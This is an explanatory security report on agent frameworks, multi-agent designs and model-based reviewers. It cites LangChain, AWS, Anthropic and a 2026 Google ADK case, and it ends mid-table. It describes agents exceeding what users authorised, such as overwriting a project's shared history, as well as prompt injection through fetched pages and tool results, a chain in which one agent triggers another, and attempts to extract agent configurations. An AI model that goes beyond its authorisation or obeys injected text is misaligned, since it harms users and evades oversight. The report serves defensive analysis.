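# How the defaults and templates of AI agent frameworks affect security

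## What a framework decides before the developer does

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, usually in a loop. A tool is an ordinary function that does something like search the web, edit a file or send an email. Developers usually build an agent from a framework or a template. A framework is reusable software that connects a model to tools, memory, other agents and people. A template is a starter project, sample configuration or documented example meant to be copied. Both come with defaults, the settings that apply unless the developer chooses others. Some defaults directly affect security because they determine which tools the model may call, where its code runs, whether a person must approve an action, and who can reach the agent over a network.

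Developers can change most of these settings, but only if they know about them, and starter examples stay short by leaving settings out.

### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so something else has to act on that text. In OpenAI's *Running agents*, a guide to the company's own framework, a run goes as follows:

1. The framework calls the model with the prepared input.
2. It inspects the output.
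3. If the output contains tool calls, it executes them and goes round again.
4. If the model has handed the work to another agent, it switches to that agent and continues.
5. If the model has given a final answer and no tool work remains, the run ends.

*Agents*, a documentation page from LangChain, a company that maintains several open-source agent libraries, gives a small example. A user asks for the most popular wireless headphones and whether they are in stock. The model writes a request to call a product search function. The framework runs the function, gets five products back, appends them to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then requests a stock check on the top product, receives the answer (ten units) and replies to the user. Answering the user's one message takes three model calls and two tool calls.

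The model only writes a function name and some arguments. The framework's code then executes the call with whatever access the surrounding program has. A firm limit on an agent therefore has to be in that code or in the system underneath it, because the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt to stay out of a folder.

The conversation is the other weak spot. According to LangChain's *create_agent*, the reference page for the company's simplest agent function, the framework adds each tool result to the list of messages that holds the user's request, then sends the list back to the model. A web page fetched by a search tool therefore ends up beside the user's words. If the page contains text phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it. Text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction is called prompt injection. The search result has crossed a trust boundary,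 a point where data or requests need checking because they pass between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other. The bare loop does not check the result unless the developer adds that step.

### What the framework adds to the loop

The simplest feature a framework adds is tool registration. The developer passes in a function, and the framework shows the model its name, description and arguments. LangChain's `create_agent` does little more by default. Memory within a conversation, storage across conversations and pauses for confirmation are all set to "none". It makes few choices for the developer, but one of them is to run any registered tool the model calls without confirmation.

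Larger frameworks have more features built in. LangChain describes Deep Agents, its bigger package, as the same tool-calling loop with extra capabilities. A developer can give the agent memory files, which the framework loads into the model's standing instructions at startup. The agent can update these files, so text that enters memory in one conversation can influence later ones. The main agent can also create a subagent that starts with a fresh context, works alone until it finishes and returns a single report. Deep Agents can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, change or contact. It also offers an approval step, in which a person must allow an action before it happens.

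### One starter example, setting by setting

LangChain's *Quickstart* for Deep Agents builds a research assistant. Apart from setting up the search tool, the code creates the agent with one function call that takes three arguments: a model name, a list containing the tool, and a short prompt telling the model it is an expert researcher. The next lines send the agent the question "What is langgraph?" and print the reply.

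Someone reading that code would count one tool. The function's reference page, LangChain's *create_deep_agent*, lists eight more: six for listing, reading, writing, editing and searching files, one for shell commands and one for delegating to subagents. The `tools` argument only ever adds to these. On its page about file permissions, LangChain names a delete tool as well. The three arguments leave at least nine matters to the framework:

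| Matter | What the example gets | How a developer changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, plus file, shell and delegation tools | A profile that hides chosen tools, or a replacement file component with a shorter list |
| File rules | None, so every file operation goes ahead | The `permissions` argument |
| File storage | Scratch space inside the framework's own state, separate for each conversation | The `backend` argument |
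| Shell commands | An error message | A backend that provides a sandbox |
| Approval | No pauses | The `interrupt_on` argument, or a file rule that pauses |
| Delegation | One general-purpose subagent, with no delegation tool of its own | A profile that disables it |
| Long-term memory | None | The `memory` argument and lasting storage |
| Web content | Passes to the model with no added check | Custom code around the tool or model call |
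| Data kept by the model provider | With an OpenAI model, retention stays on | A model object with storage turned off |

These defaults are much safer than the tool list suggests. The file tools work on scratch space, which LangChain describes as held in the framework's state and not shared between conversations, so a hijacked research assistant could not overwrite the developer's documents. The shell tool does nothing useful until someone supplies a sandbox. Problems are more likely to arise when the developer later changes the configuration. If they point `backend` at a real folder so that the agent can save its reports, the file tools can reach real files. The default rule still allows every unmatched operation, so a permission setting that posed almost no risk before now lets a hijacked agent overwrite those files.

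In the version of the example that uses the search service Tavily, the search tool by default returns five results without the full text of each page. The model fills in the arguments that control both settings, and the sample prompt allows it to change them. A developer might take "no raw page content" for a restriction, but the model can request the full text.

Frameworks also differ in whether the developer has to turn on tracing, which sends records of the agent's actions off the developer's machine. In LangChain's example, the developer creates an account and turns tracing on. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, tracing is normally included for server-side code, and the developer opens a dashboard on OpenAI's site to see the model and tool calls already there.

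### Default-open and default-closed

A default-open system allows actions until someone forbids them, while a default-closed system refuses them until someone allows them. The function call above uses both defaults, leaving file operations open and shell commands closed. When a safeguard is missing or broken, a fail-open system continues with weaker protection, while a fail-closed system stops. The shell tool fails closed because it returns an error when there is no sandbox, rather than falling back on the developer's own machine.

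Frameworks differ on what to do with an action that no rule covers. In Deep Agents an unmatched file operation goes ahead. In the Agent SDK from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a tool call that neither the rules nor the permission mode has settled goes to a function that the developer writes to make the decision, and in a mode named `dontAsk` the framework refuses it outright. (Another mode, `bypassPermissions`, approves whatever the developer has not expressly denied, so the design can be open too if someone asks for that.)

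The argument for denying access by default is much older than AI agents. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives eight design principles for protection mechanisms (the page is reprinted for a university security course in Levchenko's *Principles*, 2017). One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", which the paper credits to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Designers of a large system will think inadequately about some objects, and denying access is safer for the ones they overlook. Bugs are also easier to notice, because a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should get in, and that person complains, while a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to let the wrong person in, which ordinary use may never reveal.

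The second argument applies only partly to agents. When a file rule in Deep Agents denies an operation, the model receives the error as a tool result. It may then finish the task another way without anyone learning of the denial. A closed default still limits damage, but it may not expose mistakes as quickly as Saltzer and Schroeder expected.

Two of their other principles also apply here. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its task needs, which limits the harm from an accident or error. An assistant that answers questions from web searches has some use for scratch files, because the framework moves long search results into them, but it has no obvious need for a shell. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Deep Agents checks its file rules inside its own file tools and not in the storage beneath them, so a tool the developer wrote can reach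 the same files without a check.

Governments have since turned the principle into advice for manufacturers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerable by design* carries the October 2023 edition of guidance from three US agencies (CISA, the NSA and the FBI) and partners in a dozen other countries, which expands on a version from that April. The guidance, which also applies to AI software, defines a product as secure by default if it resists the most common attacks "out of the box", at no extra charge and with no further steps by the user. Under the guidance, customers who move away from a safe setting should know that they are taking on risk. The agencies concede that manufacturers often turn features on to make them easier to use, and that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow the advice.

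Frameworks don't fit this scheme well, because a developer who adopts one is both its customer and the manufacturer of the agent that other people will use. The framework's maker and the developer can each assume that the other has dealt with security.

The same agencies want manufacturers to publish complete and accurate security advisories. A security advisory is a public notice of a software flaw, usually with a CVE number (an entry in a shared public catalogue), a severity score and a fix. The agencies warn against judging a product harshly for having many CVEs, since a high count can reflect healthy testing. A low count is also weak evidence of security, because a default that works as its makers intended may never get an advisory, even if it offers little protection.

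### What 70 agent projects do

*Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026) compared 70 publicly available agent projects, which give a better picture of what is typical than one quickstart can. The paper uses "harness" loosely to mean the software around the model. Hu found candidates through repository searches, related papers, widely discussed projects and links from one project to the next, and froze the list on 23 March 2026. A project normally needed more than about 500 lines of code and some working functionality beyond a single model call. Hu excluded prompt collections, thin wrappers and bare demonstrations. Of the 70 projects, 67 are open-source repositories.

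Twenty-one of the 70 projects (30%) have a single agent and no way to create others. Among the other 49, the most common design is orchestrator-worker (13 projects, 18.6%), in which a supervisor divides a task among worker agents and combines their results. Twelve (17.1%) delegate through a tool call, as the quickstart's agent can, and nine (12.9%) let agents nest several levels deep. The remaining 15 use simple spawning, event-driven coordination, swarms or, in one case, a pipeline.

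Hu reports that 17% of projects run actions directly on the host machine with no sandbox, and 45% use a separate process, which isolates them only partially. Another 31% use containers, which have their own controls on files and network, and 7% use WebAssembly, a format that lets a host program grant code specific abilities one at a time. About three in five projects therefore use weaker isolation than a container.

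These figures give a rough picture. The search was systematic but not exhaustive, and the sample is lopsided. It includes Deep Agents but not LangChain or CrewAI, which served as starting points for finding other projects. Hu's notes describe 16 of the 70 projects as variants of OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant, or as related to it, so these 16 are hardly independent observations.

The coding also has limits. AI agents searched the repositories for evidence, and human researchers checked it and made the final judgements. The researchers audited 15 projects and initially agreed on 94% of fields, but Hu reports no chance-corrected agreement figure for the whole sample. Hu gives the isolation results as percentages without counts, and 45% of 70 projects would be 31.5. The figures for how often features occur together are even less reliable. For example, Hu gives the share of projects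 with both container isolation and structured safety policies as 0.89, which is impossible if only 31% have containers.

Hu's biggest gap on the question of defaults is that the codebook has a field for the kind of isolation a project has but none for whether it is on by default. A project could count as container-isolated and still ship with the container off.

### When a default misleads

A default is misleading when it lacks protection that a reasonable reader of the documentation would expect, so a weak default is not always misleading. A reasonable reader here is someone who has read the starter guide and the reference pages for the functions they use, but not the source code. Applying this test requires evidence of both what the documentation leads people to expect and what the software does.

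The open file rule in Deep Agents is not misleading by this standard. In its documentation, LangChain calls the rule a "permissive default" and lists what the rules do not cover, including custom tools and sandboxes that run shell commands. A developer who still relies on the rules to restrain a custom tool has made a mistake of misplaced trust, relying on a component for protection it does not provide or was never designed to provide.

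LangChain's description of the same function as a "production-ready foundation" is harder to judge, but it is probably not misleading. The phrase doesn't specify any protection, and LangChain goes on to explain how to add approval steps. Still, some readers will take the phrase to imply approval steps or checks on web content, and the function includes neither unless the developer requests it.

A developer may replace the built-in file component, perhaps to offer the model fewer tools. LangChain warns on its customisation page that the replacement does not inherit the file rules already set for the agent, but states on its reference page that the replacement does inherit them if it has none of its own. If the warning is correct for the installed version, a developer who relied on the reference page would lose every file rule while trying to restrict the agent's access. Passing the same rules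 to the replacement keeps them in force in either case.

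## Choosing a supervisor or other multi-agent design

The research assistant in LangChain's quickstart can already delegate to one general-purpose subagent. A developer who wants several specialised agents must decide how they will work together. The usual choice is a supervisor with several workers, which was also the most common multi-agent design among Hu's 70 projects. Every extra agent adds a point where text passes from one model to another. The design determines how much of the conversation goes with that text and what the receiving agent can do with it.

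### How a supervisor delegates

In the design that LangChain's *Subagents* recommends, the supervisor treats each worker as a tool. The page's basic example has a main agent with a single research worker, and a request goes through it like this:

1. The user's message enters the supervisor's conversation.
2. The supervisor's model writes a call to a tool named `research`, with a short query as its argument.
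3. The tool's code starts the worker with a fresh conversation. Its only message is the query, labelled as coming from the user.
4. The worker runs its own loop, calling its own tools as often as it needs to.
5. The code takes the text of the worker's last message and returns it to the supervisor as a tool result.
6. The supervisor calls another tool or answers the user.

Only two pieces of text pass between the agents. The worker never receives the user's original message, and the supervisor never receives the web pages the worker read. The worker also keeps no history between calls unless the developer gives it persistent storage for that history.

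The label in step 3 matters for security because it gives the supervisor's query the role normally used for a person's request. The supervisor's model wrote that query, possibly after reading another worker's report. If that report contained an injected instruction and the supervisor repeated it, the next worker would have no way to detect that the instruction came from a web page.

A worker's summary gives the supervisor some protection, because an instruction hidden in a web page has to survive the summary to affect the supervisor, and many probably won't. But if the summary is misleading, the supervisor has nothing to check it against. In its Deep Agents documentation, LangChain recommends subagents for "context quarantine", which it explains in the same sentence as keeping the main agent's context clean. The problem LangChain describes is large tool outputs filling up the space a model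 has for text. A developer who remembers only the phrase might mistake it for a security feature.

Each agent has its own list of tools. A supervisor with no email tool cannot send an email itself, but it can ask a worker that has one. In practice, the supervisor can do anything its workers can, so a developer who reads only the supervisor's tool list will underestimate what a hijacked supervisor could do. The example creates both agents inside one Python program, and the tool's code calls the worker like any other function. The example does not give the worker a separate login or keep it away from passwords and keys that the program holds.

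The developer can change most of this. The tool's code can pass the worker the full message history instead of a query, or return more than the last message. LangChain also describes a single `task` tool that can start any worker on a list, which lets teams build agents independently. For larger collections, the supervisor can search a registry of available agents while it runs. Anyone who can add an entry to that registry can affect where the supervisor sends work, because the supervisor chooses workers mainly by their names and descriptions.

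Running the workers inside tool functions also makes problems harder to investigate afterwards, because the usual LangGraph call for inspecting an agent's saved state doesn't return the workers' state. (LangGraph is the LangChain library underneath these agents.) A developer who wants to know which page misled a worker needs another record, such as tracing.

### The older supervisor library

Many examples use a separate package, `langgraph-supervisor`, which LangChain no longer actively maintains. LangChain tells developers to move to the design above. Developers who follow old tutorials will still end up using the package, and they can't count on a flaw in it being fixed quickly.

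LangChain's reference page for *create_supervisor*, the package's main function, shows a supervisor with two workers, one that searches the web and one that adds numbers. The user asks for the combined headcount of five large technology companies. The supervisor transfers control to a worker through a handoff tool. By default, only the worker's last message is added to the shared history, but a developer can include the worker's full history instead. By default, the function also adds a pair of messages recording each transfer.

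The `include_agent_name` setting defaults to "none", which relies on the model provider to show the supervisor the name attached to each message. According to the reference page, only OpenAI supports this. With another provider's model, the supervisor may have to infer from context which worker wrote a message. The alternative setting puts the name in the message text, which helps the supervisor tell workers apart but doesn't prove who wrote a message, because a misled worker could write another agent's name in its own text.

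The function has no argument for an agent's identity or permissions. It has an optional hook, empty by default, that runs after each call to the supervisor's model. LangChain suggests using the hook for guardrails, validation or human review.

### Handoffs and shared conversations

In a handoff, one agent passes control of the conversation to another, which then responds to the user directly. OpenAI's run loop has a step for handoffs. LangChain defines handoffs more broadly. A tool call changes a stored variable, and the new value either switches agents or gives the current agent a different prompt and set of tools.

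Under that definition, a model's tool call can change which tools are available. Suppose a support agent can only look up orders, while the refund agent it hands over to can send money. The support agent's tool list looks safe, but a customer can make the refund tool available by persuading the agent to hand over the conversation. Any firm condition on refunds has to be in the refund tool or in the code that performs the handover.

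*Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, by Nguyen and Husain (2025), describes how handoffs work in AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft. The receiving agent gets the complete conversation history and keeps control until it finishes or transfers the conversation again. Specialists can hand over to each other without going back through the first agent. CrewAI, another framework, has a hierarchical design that is closer to a supervisor design. Its central agent assigns subtasks, often rewriting a request before passing it on, and collects the results. The specialists never communicate directly.

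A shared conversation spreads information more widely than a handoff. Each agent posts its response to a common thread that all the others read, and a rule or another model decides who goes next. Nguyen and Husain cite AutoGen's documentation for one such design, where participants broadcast their responses so that everyone has the same context. If one agent copies a malicious instruction into the thread, every other agent will read it.

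| Design | Text that crosses | History that crosses | What the receiving agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain subagents | A query to the worker, its last message back | None | Use its own tools, inside the same program in the basic example |
| LangChain's older supervisor library | The worker's last message back, plus transfer notices | Only the last message is added from the worker's run | Use its own tools; no setting for identity |
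| AutoGen handoff | The conversation itself | All of it | Use its own tools and transfer to other agents |
| CrewAI hierarchy | A subtask, often reworded, and a result | Often only what the central agent passes on | Carry out the subtask and report back |
| Shared conversation | Every agent's posts | All of it | Use its own tools when its turn comes |

An agent that receives the full conversation has a better chance of detecting a malicious request than a worker that receives only a harmless-looking subtask. But it also receives any private data and injected text in that conversation. Neither default is clearly safer in general. For a worker that reads public web pages, I expect a short query to be the better choice, because that worker is the most likely to be hijacked and has little use for the user's private details.

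### What the pattern guides promise

Developers usually come across these designs in vendor guides, which present them mainly as ways to organise work. For example, AWS's *Guidance for Multi-Agent Orchestration on AWS* describes a customer support system in which a supervisor sends each query to one of four workers, which handle orders, product recommendations, personalisation and troubleshooting. AWS promises faster answers, lower support costs and more personal service.

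The guidance includes some security measures. In the version built on Amazon's AgentCore service, the customer logs in and receives a token, the service checks it, and the supervisor passes authenticated requests to the workers. These steps establish who the customer is, but they don't establish whether a worker's answer is safe to act on, which the guidance never discusses.

In one version of a supervisor system that AWS describes, the recommendation worker draws on unstructured customer feedback, and the workers also write and run database queries. Any outsider who can leave feedback can therefore put text in front of that worker, whose response then goes back through the supervisor. AWS gives each worker particular tables to read, but its description leaves unclear whether permissions enforce this division or the workers are only expected to follow it.

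The missing advice is in a separate document, AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration*, which is part of the company's Agentic AI Lens, a set of design recommendations for agent systems. The document recommends sorting agents into trust zones by role, abilities and risk, and allowing communication between zones only along documented paths. Messages that cross a trust boundary should be signed, and each coordination step should be traceable to a verified agent identity. The orchestration layer should check message formats, have narrow permissions and stop failures from spreading.

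The chapter includes a five-level maturity scale. At the lowest level, agents share a flat network, permissions are broad and recipients don't verify who sent a message. The second level adds basic network separation, the third adds message signing, and the fourth adds policies that enforce trust boundaries on tools. AWS lists putting a whole multi-agent system in a single trust zone as a common mistake, because a problem with one agent can then spread to the rest before anyone understands its extent.

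The customer-support guidance is hard to place on this scale. Its first version uses AgentCore, which the chapter associates with the fourth level, but the guidance describes no trust zones among the workers and no signed messages between them. A developer could see an advanced product in the diagram, deploy the design, and still have the single trust zone that the security chapter warns about.

| Guide | Benefit promised | Is worker output treated as untrusted? | Separate identities and permissions? | Where the security advice is |
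|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS customer-support guidance | Speed, lower cost, personalisation | Not addressed | Verifies the customer; assigns data to workers without saying what enforces it | Login and cloud access on the page, trust between agents in the Lens |
| AWS security chapter | Containing failures and tampering | In effect, when it crosses a trust boundary | Yes, both | The chapter itself |
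| LangChain's *Subagents* | Clean context, central control, parallel work | Not addressed; advice covers completeness and format | Separate tools, no separate identities | Other pages, such as the one on file permissions |

LangChain's pattern guide warns that a worker may do the research and then leave the findings out of its final message. The warning is useful, but a developer who follows it will have a worker that reports more fully, including anything that instructions on a malicious page led it to report.

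*Multi Agent*, a page from the UK AI Security Institute about its Inspect testing framework, tells developers that multi-agent designs often do no better than a simple agent. It recommends building the simple agent first and measuring any more complicated design against it. This advice is about performance, but it is also good for security, since a developer who finds that one agent is enough has no messages between agents to protect.

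### A test of two frameworks

Nguyen and Husain tried to measure whether the choice of framework affects security. They built a mock university information system twice, once in AutoGen with handoffs and once in CrewAI with a central coordinator. Both versions had the same agent roles and database access. They ran 13 scenarios on both versions with each of five models, for 130 cases in total. Seven scenarios were attempts to make the agents reveal their instructions, their tools or the other agents in the system. Most of the others were attempts to reach internal network addresses, misuse code execution or get around limits on database queries.

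The AutoGen version rejected 34 of 65 attempts (52.3%) and the CrewAI version rejected 20 (30.8%). Nguyen and Husain attribute the gap to architecture. They say that an explicit handoff gives the model another chance to refuse, the full history helps the receiving agent recognise an attack, and a central coordinator is a single point of failure.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. In the paper's full results, every scenario that succeeded against a model in AutoGen also succeeded against the same model in CrewAI, and another 14 succeeded only in CrewAI. If the two versions were equally secure, each of those 14 differences could have gone either way, and all 14 would go the same way about once in 8,000 tries. The cases aren't fully independent, as this calculation assumes, because several scenarios resemble each other, but the two systems probably did behave differently.

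It is much less clear why they differed, because the framework and the design changed together. The test cannot separate the effect of a handoff from that of AutoGen's other features, or the effect of a coordinator from that of CrewAI's other features. Differences in the wording sent to the models could also have contributed. A better experiment would compare the two designs within one framework, and one design across both frameworks.

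The gap also depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Successful attempts in AutoGen (of 13) | Successful attempts in CrewAI (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Nova Pro | 5 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 |

Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 extra successes. For the other three models combined, the difference is four cases out of 39. If architecture were the main cause, its effect should have been more even across models, unless some are much more sensitive to it than others. All five models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would refuse.

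The scoring is also a problem. Nguyen and Husain counted an attempt as successful if the agent tried to carry it out, even when an outside safeguard blocked it, and as rejected if the agents got stuck passing the request around. One of the 13 scenarios was a baseline request for legitimate student data. The totals include it, but removing it barely changes the gap. A bigger problem is that nine of the 14 extra successes involved agents revealing their configuration, which is usually less harmful than changing a record or leaking a password.

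The study is reasonable evidence that the same model can refuse different requests in different agent systems, so developers should test the finished system rather than rely on the model's reputation. It is weak evidence for choosing handoffs over a supervisor.

### One agent starting another in Google's repository

A case from 2026 shows how a message between agents can carry more authority than its author should have. The fault was in the automated workflows that helped maintain the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents. It was not in the ADK software that developers install.

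*I'll Just Call You*, by Lisichkin (2026) of the company Pillar Security, describes two kinds of agent in the project. A triage agent read pull requests (proposed code changes) from anyone on the internet. Its tools let it view, label and comment on them. A more powerful agent reviewed code and carried out requests, but only when someone with a trusted role in the project called it in a comment.

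The triage agent posted comments through an ordinary user account with collaborator status. Text in an outsider's pull request could influence those comments, and a comment from that account could start the more powerful agent. The check on the second agent worked as designed, because a collaborator's account had posted the comment, but it could not detect that the request had come from an outsider.

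The second agent could use any of its built-in tools, including shell commands. Its workflow also held a token that could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews, but could not push code. An attacker could still have made it look as though a maintainer had requested a review of a malicious change and the automated reviewer had approved it. A person would then have had to merge the change.

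Within days Google added two workflows with the same weakness. One analysed issues (reports and requests) from the public, and the other wrote code fixes when a collaborator asked. Lisichkin found that the first could start the second. This time the exposed credentials were the collaborator account's long-lived access token, a Google API key and a Google Cloud service account key. The public evidence didn't show whether the access token could change the main code directly. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for running models, in a project used to manage GitHub.

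Lisichkin reported the two problems on 2 and 5 June 2026, and Google quickly accepted both reports. Google hardened the repository in response to the first report but declined to pay a reward for it, because an attacker would still have needed to fool a maintainer. Google had removed the workflows described in the second report by 2 July, and it confirmed that fix on 21 July. It judged the impact of the second problem to be smaller than it looked, because code from the public repository went through an internal import and review before reaching Google's own codebase.

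Google had a point, since in both cases a person had to review the agents' changes before they were merged. Lisichkin credits such safeguards with preventing a compromise. The exposed keys are harder to dismiss, because a review before merging doesn't stop someone from using a stolen key elsewhere.

Lisichkin demonstrated the link between the agents in a replica of the workflows. On the real repository, other researchers had already carried out the first half of the chain by making the triage agent post text of their choosing. Lisichkin's account doesn't report that anyone used the full chain against Google. OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python*, an entry in a public database with an AI-generated summary, nonetheless treats the harm as having happened and classifies the case as an incident, though "demonstrated vulnerability" would be more accurate.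 The Pillar article calls this the first real-world case of its kind, while Lisichkin's abstract for a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference says "one of the first".

This could happen without anyone at Google designing a supervisor because the agents shared a GitHub comment thread, where some comments worked as commands and one agent could write them. The thread was effectively a shared conversation. A developer looking for trust boundaries therefore has to check both the connections drawn in the framework and the places where agents can read each other's output, such as tickets, shared files and chat channels.

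AWS's advice would have helped with only part of the problem. A verified identity for each agent would have distinguished the triage agent from a human collaborator, and a rule could then have blocked its requests. Without such a rule, signing the message would have changed nothing, because the comment did come from the triage agent.

On 17 August 2026, two weeks after the Pillar article, Google published security advice for ADK developers in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*. It warns that perimeter defenses cannot show how an agent behaves inside a system, because the model chooses its own actions based on natural language. The repository case fits that description well.

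### When separate agents help

People who favour multi-agent designs can reply that separation is a standard way to improve security. An agent that reads public web pages doesn't need access to customer records or the refund tool, and a separate agent can issue refunds without browsing the web. If one agent does both jobs, a malicious page has direct access to the refund tool. Separating them applies the principle of least privilege, which also underlies AWS's trust zones.

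The reply is right if the permissions really differ, but in many multi-agent systems they don't. LangChain notes that a subagent may have exactly the same abilities as its supervisor, in which case the benefit is a cleaner context. In Nguyen and Husain's system, the specialists had different database tools, but all of them could run Python code in a container. The separation was therefore incomplete, and their test didn't measure what full separation would have achieved.

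Separation also has to limit what the less trusted agent can cause the others to do, as the ADK case shows. The agents in that case did have different permissions, and the triage agent had only three modest tools. But it could start a more powerful agent and supply the request, so its short tool list understated what an outsider could achieve through it.

A shop might want an agent to check competitors' prices and update its own. A single agent would read competitors' pages in the same conversation where it can call the tool that changes prices. Splitting the job between a reading worker and a pricing worker makes an attack harder, because a malicious instruction on a page has to get through the reading worker's report and the supervisor's decision. It can still get through, because each step passes along free text.

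The shop gets a much firmer limit if ordinary code accepts only a product number and a price from the reading worker, because a sentence can't fit into those fields. The reader should have no other route to the pricing worker. A hijacked reader could still report a false price, so the pricing tool should refuse changes above a set size. With this design, the supervisor loses the reader's comments about, say, a competitor's clearance sale. For some tasks, the ability to handle such comments is the reason for using a language model, so the developer will have to let free text through and keep the powerful tools out of reach by other means.

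## Deciding whether a reviewing model counts as a safeguard

When a developer has to let free text reach a powerful tool, an easy precaution is to add a second model call that checks the first one's output. Pattern catalogues call this reflection, in which a model criticises its own or another model's draft or plan before the program uses it. Researchers developed reflection to get better answers, and it may not also stop harmful actions.

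### Where the loop came from

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its simplest form:

1. A model writes a draft.
2. The same model receives the draft and a prompt asking for specific criticism.
3. The model receives the draft and the criticism, and writes a revision.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the criticism signals that the work is finished or the loop reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.

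"Self-Refine" tested having a model critique and revise its own output on seven tasks, such as writing dialogue, speeding up code and fitting up to 30 given concepts into a sentence. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, but maths scores barely moved. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a model that turns the score into written advice for the next attempt. The agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. It also solved 91% of a set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. But in the question-answering tests, the evaluator scored each answer by comparing it with the correct one, which a deployed agent doesn't have.

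In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of loop with and without access to the correct answers. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5% when the program had the correct answers, because it stopped revising as soon as an answer was right. Without that check, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. Debate between several copies of a model was also less accurate than a majority vote, scoring 83.0% with nine responses, compared with 88.2% for a vote over nine separate answers.

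*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of this research, concluded that self-correction works when reliable outside feedback is available. It found no successful case in general tasks when the feedback came only from prompting a model. It also found that large-scale fine-tuning can teach models to correct themselves, so current models may not lose accuracy as the 2023 models did.

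All of these experiments measured task quality. Nobody in them was trying to get a harmful action past the critic.

Developers have since varied both the reviewer and what it reviews. An agent can criticise its own draft in the same conversation, or a separate critic can review the draft using its own prompt and perhaps a different model. Some reviewers judge a proposed tool call instead of a text. The timing of the review matters a great deal for security, because a critic that reads only the final report is too late to block an email the agent sent during its research.

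When Self-Refine reaches its limit on rounds, the program returns the latest draft even if the critic is still reporting problems. That is sensible for an essay, but if a developer reuses the loop as a security check, the check fails open.

### Quality claims and safety claims

Most guides present reflection as a way to get better work. *Lesson 4*, a tutorial on agent design patterns, compares it to a writer revising an article and says it gives "significantly better results". Research supports these claims about quality where the feedback is reliable. SitePoint, a site for web developers, lists infinite loops as the key risk of reflection, and rising costs as the key risk of a related design in which an evaluator scores each attempt. Neither entry mentions the risk that a bad output passes the review.

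Microsoft makes a stronger claim in a blog post about agents for businesses. After describing agents that double-check calculations and fill in missing details, Microsoft says the loop gives companies "confidence that AI-driven processes are safe, consistent, and auditable". The post offers no evidence that the loop makes these processes safe. An agent that follows an injected instruction to pay a stranger can still pass a check of its calculations.

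In Google Cloud's pattern guide, a critic "acts as a security auditor" for generated code, for example by scanning it for vulnerabilities or verifying that it passes all the unit tests. Running the tests gives a result that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but a critic built from a prompt alone can only read the code, so both checks depend on the model's opinion. The guide lists delay and cost as the pattern's drawbacks. For security, it refers readers to other products, which control network traffic, give agents identities and keep a registry of verified tools.

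*「マルチエージェントシステム」設計パターン8選*, an article on the Japanese technology site @IT, describes Google's version of the pattern as a critic that applies hard-coded criteria or logic checks, and suggests it for compliance reviews. Hard-coded criteria would be a real control, but copying only the two-agent diagram leaves them out.

Some guides call the same design "maker-checker", a term from banking, where one employee enters a payment and another must authorise it. In the workshop page *Maker-Checker (Reflection) Pattern*, the checker releases the output by replying "APPROVED". The bank's rule works because the second employee is a different person with separate duties, but the checker in a template may be the same model with a different prompt.

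Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* does better by separating quality review from security. It recommends group discussions, including maker-checker loops, for quality control and compliance validation, and notes that these agents typically don't change running systems. A checker's mistake there lets through a bad document rather than a bad action. The separate security section recommends authentication, least privilege and audit trails, and doesn't mention a checker.

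The blog post comes closest to failing this report's standard for misleading defaults, because a reasonable reader could take "safe" to include protection from attacks. Google's "security auditor" is a milder case, since the guide describes what the critic examines.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on a model used as a safeguard. In the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, a language model rather than a person decides whether many of the agent's actions may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, auto mode stops about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It also blocks roughly 0.4% of harmless commands.

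Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the 17% comes from 52 real actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The reviewing model missed about nine of them, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, so it is much more precise.

The reviewer works in two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks each action, with instructions to err towards blocking. On its own, it missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Whatever it blocks goes to a second stage, which reasons at more length and can let the action through. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to about 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, because it could only overturn blocks. A developer copying a two-stage design needs to check whether the second stage can also block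 actions that the first allowed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's shared history.

Two other sources show how much the miss rate depends on the test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds results from August, including some for attacks written by the safety company Apollo Research. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a separate test of ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches or cancelling a job.

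| Harmful actions tested | Number | Share let through |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
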